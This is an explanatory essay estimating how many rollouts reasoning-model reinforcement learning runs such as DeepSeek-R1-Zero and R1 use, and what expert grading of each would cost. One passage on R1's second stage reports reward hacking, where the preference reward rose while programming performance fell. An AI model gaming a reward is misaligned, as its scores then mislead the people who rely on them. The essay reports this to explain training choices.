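# What it would cost to have experts grade every rollout in reasoning-model reinforcement learning

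## The quantities in the calculation and how they fit together

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before answering. Developers make such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, the attempt receives a numerical score, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), took about 5.3 million scores. A computer program supplied all of them, because DeepSeek trained the model on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program can check.

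A lot of valuable work has no program that can grade it. Nobody can write a few lines of code that tell a good legal opinion from a bad one, for example, so the obvious substitute is a person who knows the law. Whether anyone could afford this depends on how many answers need a score, how many experts grade each one, how long each expert spends per answer, what they charge, and the budget.

### From sampled answers to changed weights

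Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils the training down to a short cycle: sample several answers to each of several questions, shift the weights toward the correct ones, then go round again over the same questions. One complete answer, reasoning included, is a rollout. The rollouts for a single question form a group. Each update of the weights is a training step, and one batch of sampling, a generation round, may supply several steps. (Usage varies. In DeepSeek's paper "rollout" sometimes means the whole round.)

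The usual way to turn scores into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) calls the current standard for training on checkable answers. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well the model will do, and measures each actual score against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and measures each rollout against its own group. If a group has G rollouts with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

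Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

A positive advantage makes the update raise the probability of that rollout, a negative one lowers it, and a zero advantage has no effect. The same advantage applies to every token (word or piece of a word) in the answer. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the model, and often penalises drift from a reference copy, but neither changes the number of scores a run needs.

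Suppose a model writes four answers to a legal question and a lawyer marks them 8, 6, 5 and 1 out of ten. The mean is 5, the deviations are 3, 1, 0 and −4, and their squares sum to 26. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) divides by G when calculating the standard deviation, which here gives a variance of 26/4 = 6.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.55. Dividing by G − 1 instead, as some statistical software does, would shrink all four advantages by 13 percent without changing their signs or order.

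| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Advantage if the lawyer never marks D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | −1.07 |
| D | 1 | −4 | −1.57 | none |

The last column shows why a missing score matters. Without D, the mean of the remaining three scores rises to 6.33, so training discourages answer B, which it would have encouraged with all four scores. B's own score is unchanged, but its advantage also depends on the other scores in the group.

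The method still runs if it leaves out D and trains on groups of three. But D then adds nothing except the cost of generating it, and the run is in effect a smaller one with a rougher baseline. Every rollout the model is to learn from therefore needs a score, and the calculation has to count the scored rollouts. The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* computes a reward for each sampled output before it makes any update from that batch. Experts can't grade the answers before the run starts, because each batch comes from the model as it stands at that point in training.

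Some of the scores will also buy nothing. If all the rollouts in a group receive the same mark, every deviation is zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and implementations simply set the advantages to zero. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, work out how often this happens with pass/fail marks. If each rollout passes with probability p, independently of the others, the whole group ties with probability

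pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

For a hard question with p = 0.1 and a group of eight, that comes to 0.43. The model learns nothing from about four in ten such groups, and nobody can tell which ones until the experts have graded them.

Finer marks can reduce ties, since eight answers that all fail can still fail by different amounts. In an experiment on rewriting search queries, Bansal and colleagues found that scores differed within 44 percent of groups under a graded reward, compared with 6.5 percent under a binary one. More than half the groups were therefore still tied under the graded reward, which came from formulas and a language model following experts' criteria. A person marking freely out of ten might produce fewer ties, or might give many answers the same mark.

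### Verifiers, and work that only an expert can judge

A verifier is a program that scores rollouts. Lambert gives two simple examples. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and puts its final answer in a marked box. The program extracts the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77. In the second, the model is asked for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the program runs the model's code on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the same two methods, plus an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.

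Comparing two short strings takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. Running tests takes longer but requires no human time. The human labour behind a verifier goes into the answer key or test suite, which someone prepares once per question and the program reuses for every rollout. The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64 outputs per question, so one key could have served for all 64, while an expert would have had to read each one.

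The verifier's task is also easier than the one we would normally give an expert. DeepSeek's accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, whereas a lawyer grading a legal opinion would also need to check the reasoning.

Research plans are a clear case of work without a verifier. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, state that a research plan "admits no verifiable answer". The real test would be to carry the plan out, but Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, rule that out as infeasible for open-ended scientific questions. They rely instead on the fact that experienced researchers can often spot the flaws in a plan before anyone runs it. But they trained against a reward model, which stands in for the expert, and used human experts only for one final evaluation "due to cost and speed constraints".

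Law is more mixed. *PRBench* (2025), a set of professional tasks with scoring criteria, includes a question about a New Hampshire wiretapping indictment and a recording of police officers. One criterion is that the answer cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 appeals court decision, as the prevailing law. A text search could almost check that. Others require the answer to recommend dismissing the indictment on the right constitutional grounds, and to grade those the checker has to follow an argument from the law to the facts. Such a list makes much of the grading easier, but it applies to only one question, and a lawyer has to write it or at least vouch for it.

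The expertise needed for grading can also be narrow. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), seven members of a Japanese law faculty graded AI-written exam essays by hand, each assigned to a specific subject. Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, report a similar constraint in finance. They say that judging a rewritten query takes knowledge of regulation and of the institution's own terminology, and that too few people have this knowledge to give feedback at the scale reinforcement learning normally requires.

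### What a set of expert judgments costs

An expert judgment is one qualified person's score or comparison of model output. The cost of judging a whole run by hand is then

cost = rollouts × graders per rollout × (minutes per judgment / 60) × hourly rate

In a hypothetical run of 2,000 rollouts, two lawyers each spend 15 minutes marking every answer and charge 80 dollars an hour. That makes 4,000 judgments and 1,000 hours of work, which costs 80,000 dollars, or 20 dollars a judgment. The formula covers only paid marking time. Recruiting the lawyers, training them to mark consistently and settling their disagreements would cost extra.

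The evaluation by Goel and colleagues fits the same formula. They took 100 research goals, gave each to three experts, and allotted 45 minutes to each annotation:

100 × 3 × 45/60 = 225 hours

At an assumed 100 dollars an hour, the 225 hours of expert time would cost 22,500 dollars. The expert compared and scored two plans in each session, so each plan took about 22.5 minutes. The minutes in any such estimate have to be labeled as per answer or per pair, because confusing the two doubles or halves the result.

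The worked examples use a base case of one grader per rollout, 10 minutes per judgment and 100 dollars an hour, or 16.67 dollars a judgment. These numbers are assumptions chosen because they are easy to multiply, and both the minutes and the rate need testing against evidence. A first check is Lambert's estimate that a single piece of human preference data costs around 1 dollar or more, and sometimes above 10 dollars per prompt. The base case is somewhat higher, which seems about right for a specialist who has to read a long answer properly.

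At the base rate, grading one group of eight rollouts costs 133 dollars. With pass/fail grades on the earlier hard question, where a tenth of rollouts pass, the model learns from only 57 percent of groups, so each useful group costs about 234 dollars. The cost formula doesn't show this increase because it covers all the judgments in a run, including those the model learns nothing from.

### The gap, and why it is in powers of ten

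A total cost means little until there is a budget to set it against. The gap does this in a single number:

gap = log₁₀ (judgments needed / judgments the budget can buy)

The invented run needs 4,000 judgments at 20 dollars each. A budget of 8,000 dollars buys 400, so the ratio of judgments needed to judgments bought is 10, and the gap is one order of magnitude. The gap would be 0 with a budget of 80,000 dollars, which just covers the run, and 3 with a budget of 80 dollars. A negative gap means there is money left over. If every judgment has the same price, dividing the total cost by the budget gives the same ratio.

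A budget can also be measured in hours. Goel and colleagues trained with groups of eight plans per research goal, and their machine-learning training set holds 6,872 goals, so one full pass would produce 54,976 plans. If three experts each spent 22.5 minutes on every plan, as in the final evaluation, grading would take roughly 61,800 hours. That is about 275 times the 225 hours the study used, a gap of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The gap is hard to interpret without the number of graders per plan, since using one expert instead of three reduces it to just under 2.

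Logarithms are useful here because the cost is a product, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms. Doubling either the minutes or the hourly rate adds about 0.3 to the gap, whatever the other inputs are, and multiplying the budget by ten subtracts 1. A reader who disagrees with an assumption can therefore correct the answer without redoing the whole calculation.

The inputs are also too uncertain to justify more precision than this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors with no special expertise compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average. The research-plan experts had 45 minutes per comparison, nearly 700 times as long, though both studies collected human comparisons of a model's behaviour. Most of that gap comes from the difference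 between the tasks, but even for a fixed task an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The budget is an input that somebody chooses rather than measures.

Suppose the base case underestimates both the time and the hourly rate, and an expert really needs 20 minutes and charges $200 an hour. The cost quadruples and the gap grows by 0.6. If the gap was 3, the run was already far over budget, and the correction doesn't change that conclusion. If it was −0.3, the correction takes the run from half the budget to twice the budget. Stating the gap to one decimal place makes it fairly clear which conclusions would still hold if the estimates were wrong, whereas a total quoted to the nearest thousand dollars would hide this.

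Christiano and colleagues used judges who needed no qualifications and only a few seconds per judgment. They still considered direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and concluded that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude.

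## Counting the rollouts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, from the same general-purpose base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero went straight into reinforcement learning, without first training on worked examples. R1, the version meant for ordinary users, went through two stages of reinforcement learning, with fine-tuning (training the model to reproduce example answers) before each. DeepSeek published every setting needed to count R1-Zero's rollouts. It left out one of the numbers needed for R1, and the run time gives only a rough estimate of it.

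### R1-Zero, counted two ways

Each training step of R1-Zero used 32 different questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, so the total is

32 × 16 × 10,400 = 512 × 10,400 = 5,324,800 rollouts

This is right only if every step used fresh rollouts. Some reinforcement learning runs train on the same batch several times, and multiplying steps by batch size would then count the same scores more than once. It helps to check from the generation side. In each generation round R1-Zero produced 8,192 outputs, which the training software split at random into 16 batches and used once each. At 16 steps per round, 10,400 steps took 650 rounds:

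650 × 8,192 = 5,324,800 rollouts

The second calculation confirms that the published settings are consistent and that no rollout was used in more than one step. It is not independent evidence that DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, because 8,192 divided by 16 is 512, which guarantees that the totals agree. The same check works for any run that reports the outputs per round, the steps per round and how often each output is reused.

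DeepSeek's "step" is a single update, according to a caption to its training curves. If a step were a whole generation round, the run would have had about 85 million rollouts, roughly 16 times the count based on single updates.

Guessing the settings can produce a much larger error. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an outside estimate, appeared soon after the model's release in January 2025, before DeepSeek had stated the batch and group sizes. It took about 8,000 steps from DeepSeek's plots and borrowed 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question from the company's earlier work. Those inputs imply 524 million rollouts, 98 times the real number. The article called the borrowed sizes its biggest source of uncertainty, but its example of a possible error was a factor of two. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*,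 DeepSeek later clarified technical details in response to peer reviewers.

### How many different questions

DeepSeek reports that the 10,400 steps equal 1.6 epochs, or passes through all the training questions. At 32 questions per step, the run drew 332,800 questions, counting repeats, from a set of 332,800 / 1.6 = 208,000 different questions.

The table of training data in *DeepSeek-R1* lists far fewer than 208,000 questions. It has 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, or 80,000 in all. The accompanying text mentions a further 8,000 bug-fixing problems. DeepSeek also used 66,000 general questions and apparently another 12,000 that test whether the model avoids harmful answers, but it describes both sets as additions for R1. Including them all brings the total to only about 166,000.

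| Set of questions | Number | Passes in 10,400 steps | Rollouts per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by 1.6 epochs | 208,000 | 1.6 | 25.6 |
| Four reasoning categories in the table | 80,000 | 4.2 | 66.6 |
| The same plus bug-fixing problems | 88,000 | 3.8 | 60.5 |
| Everything, including general and harmlessness questions | 166,000 | 2.0 | 32.1 |

Rounding can't explain the mismatch, because any value from 1.55 to 1.65 epochs gives between 202,000 and 215,000 questions. Perhaps DeepSeek trimmed the data between training R1-Zero and writing the table, or perhaps it counted epochs unusually. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature*, repeats the table. In the preprint, DeepSeek promises to release the data publicly but gives "xxx" in place of the address, so readers of the preprint can't count the questions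 themselves.

The number of questions doesn't affect the total of 5.3 million rollouts, but it does determine how many rollouts each question gets and so how often each answer key is reused. If experts wrote a rubric for each question instead of grading each answer, 208,000 questions would need 2.6 times as many rubrics as 80,000.

To keep the scoring automatic, DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness is hard to determine, and limited its science questions to multiple choice. A run on legal opinions or research plans might need a different number of rollouts to make comparable progress. The 5.3 million figure is best read as the size of one successful run, on tasks where an extra score cost almost nothing.

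### The two stages of R1

R1's training began with fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Reinforcement learning followed, again with 32 questions and 16 answers per step, and with an extra automatic reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate a large set of new examples, fine-tuned the base model on them, and ran a second stage of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek kept most of the settings for this second stage, naming a lower sampling temperature (which makes outputs less random) as the key difference. If the batch size also stayed the same, the second stage used

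1,700 × 512 = 870,400 rollouts

DeepSeek waited until the last 400 of those steps to add general requests, such as creative writing and editing, and to score the answers with reward models. These steps, with 204,800 rollouts, are the closest it came to the problem of grading work that has no answer key. They also included reasoning questions, in a proportion DeepSeek doesn't give, so 204,800 is an upper limit on the rollouts that received a preference-based score.

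These scores came from models rather than people. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough average verdict. That makes at least 264,000 machine judgments, more than the number of rollouts in the 400 steps. DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

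DeepSeek kept this part short because longer training against the preference reward could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without giving better answers. In a plot covering about 700 steps, the reward rises while the model's performance on competitive programming problems from Codeforces falls. So 204,800 is a poor guide to how many rollouts a run on general tasks would need with a reliable grader. Expert graders who were harder to fool might make a longer run worthwhile, which would raise the total cost.

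The missing number is the length of the first stage. DeepSeek gives the stage's batch size, learning rate and other settings but no step count, and the training details in the *Nature* supplement don't supply one either. What DeepSeek does report is time. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU) made by Nvidia, and R1 took roughly 80 hours on the same machines. At R1-Zero's average pace, that gives

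80 × 10,400 / 198 ≈ 4,200 steps

4,200 × 512 ≈ 2.2 million rollouts

for both stages together. Subtracting the known 1,700 steps leaves about 2,500 for the first stage, or 1.3 million rollouts.

There are a few reasons to distrust this estimate. A minor one is that DeepSeek gives the duration as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four days is 96 hours. The reported computing time fits 80 hours better, since 512 GPUs running for 80 hours use 40,960 GPU-hours and DeepSeek's cost table lists 41,000. Using 96 hours would raise the estimate to 2.6 million rollouts.

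The 80 hours may also include some fine-tuning. The main fine-tuning set has about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total, and DeepSeek trained on it two or three times. Epoch AI estimates that the base model's original training took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate the fine-tuning would take 1,600 to 2,300 GPU-hours, at most 6 percent of the total, though shorter jobs may run less efficiently.

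The assumption of equal pace is much weaker. Long answers take longer to generate, and R1-Zero's answers grew throughout training. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. R1 started from a model that had already learned to reason at length, which would slow the early steps. But its first stage kept the lower maximum, which would speed up the longest steps. It isn't obvious which effect was larger.

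At twice R1-Zero's pace, R1 would have used 4.3 million rollouts. At half the pace, it would have used 1.1 million, leaving only about 400 steps for the first stage. That seems too few, because DeepSeek describes updating the reference copy of the model every 400 steps during that stage. The estimate is probably accurate to within a factor of two (0.3 orders of magnitude).

| Run | Training steps | Rollouts | Basis |
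|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 10,400 | 5,324,800 | Published settings |
| R1, first stage | about 2,500 | about 1.3 million | Estimate from run time |
| R1, second stage | 1,700 | 870,400 | Published steps, batch size assumed unchanged |
| Both models | about 14,600 | about 7.5 million | Sum |

### What the computing cost

R1-Zero used 512 GPUs for 198 hours, or 101,376 GPU-hours. DeepSeek rounds this to 101,000 and assumes a rental price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour, for a total of 202,000 dollars. Divided by the number of rollouts, this comes to 3.8 cents each, or about 68 seconds on one GPU. This covers generating the answer and its share of the weight updates.

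One expert judgment costs 16.67 dollars in the base case, about 440 times as much. Judging every R1-Zero rollout at that price would cost about 89 million dollars.

R1's training took 41,000 GPU-hours and cost $82,000, and preparing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours and $10,000. The total for R1-Zero and R1 was $294,000, excluding the base model. Epoch AI estimates that the base model's original training cost about $5.3 million, 26 times as much as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

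Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero cost around 1 million dollars, about five times the reported figure, even though its inputs overstated the number of rollouts by a factor of 98. The errors partly cancelled because the estimate also made each rollout about 20 times too cheap. It assumed that the GPUs would work as efficiently as they had in the base model's training, and it used an average answer length of 4,000 tokens. A plausible compute cost is therefore weak evidence that the rollout count behind it is right. The time-based estimate for R1 is more reliable, since it compares two runs by the same company on the same hardware, with models of the same size.

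### Scored answers outside the count

The largest known omission within R1's own training is the set of answers sampled for its main fine-tuning. DeepSeek used the model from the end of the first stage to generate several answers to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones, a method called rejection sampling. It also discarded answers that were hard to read, which left about 600,000 examples. DeepSeek doesn't report how many answers it generated, but each one it kept or rejected for correctness had to be graded, so there were at least 600,000 to grade. If half had passed, there would have been 1.2 million, more than in the whole second stage of reinforcement learning.

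The number of rejected answers can't be calculated from GPU time. At R1-Zero's 68 GPU-seconds per rollout, the 5,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek spent on fine-tuning data would have produced only about 264,000 answers, fewer than half the number it kept. Generating an answer without updating any weights evidently takes less GPU time, but calculating how much less would require the number of rejected answers.

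This phase used more than simple programs to check answers. For part of the data, DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the model's answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. For the initial fine-tuning, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model produced more examples in that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek gives the size of this set only as "thousands", so the human effort was tiny compared with the 5.3 million rollouts.

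DeepSeek's other training runs add many more rollouts. To compare reinforcement learning with imitation of R1's answers, DeepSeek trained a smaller model with 32 billion parameters (weights) for over 10,000 steps, again at 512 rollouts a step. That is at least 5.1 million rollouts, nearly as many as R1-Zero used. DeepSeek also trained a 7-billion-parameter model for about 10,000 steps but didn't state the batch size. Before training R1-Zero and R1, it ran preparatory experiments on a model of about 30 billion parameters, and its early attempts with two smaller models produced no meaningful gains on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek gives no rollout counts for these earlier trials.

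Trial runs take up much of the computing budget at other companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6 percent of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. These figures don't cover DeepSeek, and they include all kinds of computing, much of which involves no scored answers. But if expert judgments followed the same pattern, a developer would need between 4 and 10 times as many as the final run alone requires, adding 0.6 to 1.0 orders of magnitude to the gap. A developer who paid experts by the hour would presumably run far fewer trials and risk discovering a bad setting only in the expensive final run.

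Evaluation adds fewer answers to grade than training does. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question on its hardest mathematics and science tests, 16 on the MATH test and 8 on one coding test. The MATH set has 500 questions, so testing one version of the model on it takes 8,000 scored answers, slightly less than one generation round. DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's MATH accuracy during training, and each version it tested needed another 8,000 scores. Testing 50 versions would add 400,000 scores, or 7.5 percent of the R1-Zero total.

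## Counting the rollouts in open replications and later runs

R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts are fairly typical of a large reasoning run. Other groups have published enough detail to count or estimate the rollouts in ten more runs, which range from about 100,000 to about 15 million. Few groups state the total, so the reader has to multiply the questions per batch, the answers per question and the number of steps. Groups also define "batch" and "step" differently, and one common misreading changes the total by a factor of 16, which moves the gap by 1.2 orders of magnitude.

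### Steps are a poor unit

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, report that they beat a DeepSeek model with a tenth of the training steps. The model they beat is DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter comparison run, and they started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. But each of their steps used 128 questions with 64 answers each, or 8,192 rollouts, where DeepSeek's used 512. They trained for 1,100 steps on the full set of questions and another 100 on the hardest ones:

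128 × 64 × 1,200 = 9,830,400 rollouts

DeepSeek's run used at least 5.1 million rollouts. Hu and colleagues' run took a tenth as many steps but needed nearly twice as many scores, so it would have cost more for anyone paying per score. Hu and colleagues used PPO and updated its second network 12 times per batch. Counting those updates as steps would wrongly give 118 million rollouts.

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tested directly whether learning depends on the number of training steps or the number of rollouts. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with eight answers per question, until it scored about 77 percent on two years of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They repeated this with different numbers of questions per step, raising the learning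 rate (how far each step moves the weights) in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

| Questions per update | Updates to reach the target | Rollouts used in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 102,400 |
| 128 | 120 | 122,880 |
| 256 | 60 | 122,880 |
| 512 | 30 | 122,880 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 122,880 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 196,608 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 196,608 |

As the batch grew from 128 to 1,024 questions, the number of updates fell by a factor of eight and the number of rollouts stayed the same. (The match is exact partly because Li and colleagues only tested the model at intervals.) Batches larger than that wasted rollouts. They also compared groups of 8 and 16 answers per question and found that learning depended on the total number of answers, regardless of how many each question got.

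### Updates and generation rounds

The factor of 16 comes from a recipe that many later projects have copied. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, sampled 16 answers to each of 512 questions in every generation round, which makes 8,192 rollouts. They report a training mini-batch (the portion used for one update) of 512 and 16 updates per round, so this 512 counts answers rather than questions. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *RLEP*, who reran the recipe at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describe the same setup as 16 updates of 32 questions each, which at 16 answers per question is again 512 rollouts per update.

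The main *DAPO* chart measures progress in updates, and Yu and colleagues say they needed half as many as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run. Since that run took a little over 10,000, theirs took about 5,000:

5,000 × 512 = 2.56 million rollouts, in about 312 rounds

Mistaking the 5,000 steps for generation rounds would give a total of 41 million rollouts. Comparing step counts with DeepSeek's is still fair here, because both runs used 512 rollouts per update.

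A step in a paper that uses this recipe can mean a whole round, in which case the step count should not be divided by 16. For *HEAPA*, an Amazon project on choosing better training questions, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the same 512 questions and 16 answers, for 1,000 steps with GRPO or 500 with the *DAPO* recipe. Their published algorithm draws a full batch of questions and samples a full set of answers in every step, so the runs used 8.2 million and 4.1 million rollouts. Treating each step as a single update of 512 answers would give only 512,000 and 256,000. Zhang and colleagues also seem to mean rounds, because the time they report for a step includes the time spent sampling. Their 400-step baseline would therefore have used 3.3 million rollouts.

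When the wording leaves room for doubt, the number of passes through the questions can settle it. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to build websites. Each rollout was a working session of up to 75 turns, and a reward model scored the finished site. A batch held 384 requests with eight attempts at each, or 3,072 rollouts, and the run lasted 35 updates. Chi and colleagues also list a mini-batch of 384. If that meant 384 attempts, each batch would have supplied eight updates and the run would have got through only about 1,700 requests. They say, however, that the 35 updates made up one pass through about 14,000 requests, and 35 × 384 is 13,440. Each update must have used a whole batch:

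384 × 8 × 35 = 107,520 rollouts

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) avoids most of this confusion by labelling each experiment with four numbers, including the rollout batch size, the training batch size, and the number of times the software reuses each rollout. If every paper reported these numbers and the number of rounds, readers would not have to reconstruct the rollout counts.

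### Answers that are scored and then thrown away

The 2.56 million figure for *DAPO* leaves out part of the scoring. Yu and colleagues discard tied groups, whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keep sampling new questions until they have a full batch of mixed ones. Their algorithm computes the rewards first and filters afterwards. If the software discards a share d of the groups, the number of answers that need a score is

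scored = kept / (1 − d)

Two other groups' experience gives some idea of how large d can be. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) imitated the recipe on an 8-billion-parameter model at Meta. They sampled 1,280 answers per batch, dropped the ties without replacing them, and noted that more than 768 remained. So they lost less than 40 percent of the answers, and their correction factor would be at most 1.67.

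Zhang and colleagues saw the problem grow during training. Each step took about 220 seconds until step 230 and about 360 seconds after that, because filling the batch took more sampling. Updating the weights presumably took no longer than before, so the sampling must have grown by more than the 64 percent increase in total time, unless the answers also became longer. This fits Yu and colleagues' observation that the share of questions the model always gets right keeps rising as it improves.

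The *DAPO* run would have needed 4.3 million scores at a discard rate of 40 percent and 5.1 million at 50 percent. The higher figure equals the number for the DeepSeek run, which *DAPO* beat in half the steps. Discarded rollouts hardly matter when a program does the scoring, but in the base case an expert would charge 267 dollars to grade each group of 16 that the software then discards.

Choosing better questions reduces the waste. By the tie formula given earlier, a group of 16 ties 44 percent of the time if the model passes the question 95 percent of the time, and almost never if it passes half the time. Li and colleagues therefore favoured questions with pass rates near one half. Before training, they removed questions the model always or never solved, which left 4,853 from a collection derived from the 17,000 used for *DAPO*. But finding useful questions also requires scoring answers.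 Eight attempts at each of 17,000 questions would require 136,000 scores, more than the 122,880 rollouts used in training.

The correction for filtering applies only when the software refills the batch. Khatri and colleagues' own recipe drops tied groups and continues with a smaller batch, so the nominal batch size already includes every rollout scored. Chi and colleagues turned the filter off.

Several smaller items also fall outside the usual count:

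- Khatri and colleagues tested their model every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out questions, with 16 answers to each. Over 7,400 steps that comes to about 1.2 million more scores.
- In a separate set of PPO runs, Li and colleagues spent the first 30 batches training only the second network, and left those answers out of their comparison.
- Wang and colleagues at Amazon had the model write new questions during training. An OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, then tried to supply the answers to 281,000 of them across two sets of training data, and 69 percent passed the filters. Without such a model, an expert would have had to work out those answers.

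The count can also be too high. Zhang and colleagues' method adds two old, successful answers to each group of 16 new ones, so the model trains on 18 answers per question, but only 16 need a new score.

### A batch of 2,048

The largest run in this collection is also the hardest to interpret. To test whether the early part of a reinforcement learning run predicts how it will end, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours with a recipe they call ScaleRL. Most of their experiments used 48 questions with 16 answers each, or 768 rollouts per update. At that rate, 7,400 steps would produce about 5.7 million rollouts.

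That is wrong, because the largest run used a larger batch. Khatri and colleagues give its size as 2,048, and in one place they call this 2,048 "prompts", meaning questions. With 16 answers to each, an update would use 32,768 rollouts and the run 242 million. If 2,048 is instead the number of answers, the total is

2,048 × 7,400 = 15,155,200 rollouts

The evidence that 2,048 counts answers is strong. Khatri and colleagues define 768 as a number of answers, then list it with 512 and 2,048 as batch sizes. Elsewhere they describe their larger batches as 2.5 times the usual size, and 2,048 is 2.7 times 768, whereas 32,768 is 43 times 768.

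The size of the question set supports the same conclusion. About 52,000 questions were available for training. With 128 questions per update (2,048 answers in groups of 16), the run would have gone through the set about 18 times. With 2,048 questions per update, it would have done so 291 times, which seems unlikely because the recipe permanently drops questions once the model passes them 90 percent of the time.

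Computing time is a weaker check. At the usual batch size, the first 1,000 or so steps took about 1,500 GPU-hours, or 7 GPU-seconds per rollout. The largest run used 24 GPU-seconds per rollout if it had 15.2 million rollouts, or 1.5 if it had 242 million. Khatri and colleagues mention that answers were longer with the larger batch, so we would expect some slowdown, but a speedup of almost five times is much harder to explain. "Prompts" was almost certainly a slip, and 15.2 million is the number to use.

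The rollout counts for two related runs are uncertain. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model that uses only part of its network for each token, for 7,100 steps. They don't say which batch size they used, so the total could be 5.5 million or 14.5 million rollouts. They also report that an earlier run, ProRL, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps with a batch size of 64, using 16,000 GPU-hours. If the batch was 64 answers, the run had 128,000 rollouts that each took seven and a half minutes of GPU time, while DeepSeek needed 68 seconds per rollout on a far larger model. If the batch was 64 questions with an assumed 16 answers to each, ProRL had about 2 million rollouts at 28 seconds each, which is easier to believe.

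### The range across runs

In the table, "kept" means the count excludes discarded groups. High confidence means the published settings determine the number shown. Medium means one factor was inferred, or the total leaves out an unknown number of discarded groups from a long run. Low means the batch or group size is assumed.

| Run | Model size (parameters) | Questions × answers per round | Steps | Rollouts | Confidence |
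|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, largest ScaleRL run | 8 billion | 128 × 16 | 7,400 | 15.2 million | Medium |
| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | 17 billion active | 48 × 16 or 128 × 16 | 7,100 | 5.5 or 14.5 million | Low |
| Hu and colleagues | 32 billion | 128 × 64 | 1,200 | 9.8 million | High |
| Wang and colleagues, GRPO | 7 billion | 512 × 16 | 1,000 | 8.2 million | High |
| Wang and colleagues, *DAPO* recipe | 7 billion | 512 × 16 | 500 | 4.1 million kept | Medium |
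| Zhang and colleagues, baseline | 7 billion | 512 × 16 | 400 | 3.3 million | Medium |
| Yu and colleagues | 32 billion | 512 × 16 | about 5,000 updates (312 rounds) | 2.6 million kept | Medium |
| ProRL, from Khatri and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 64 × 16 | about 2,000 | 2.0 million | Low |
| Li and colleagues, 128-question batch | 30 billion | 128 × 8 | 120 | 122,880 kept | High |
| Chi and colleagues | 9 billion | 384 × 8 | 35 | 107,520 | High |

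The largest rollout total is 141 times the smallest, a difference of 2.1 orders of magnitude before any assumptions about experts. Model size explains little of this difference. The 8-billion-parameter run used the most rollouts, and a 30-billion-parameter run used among the fewest.

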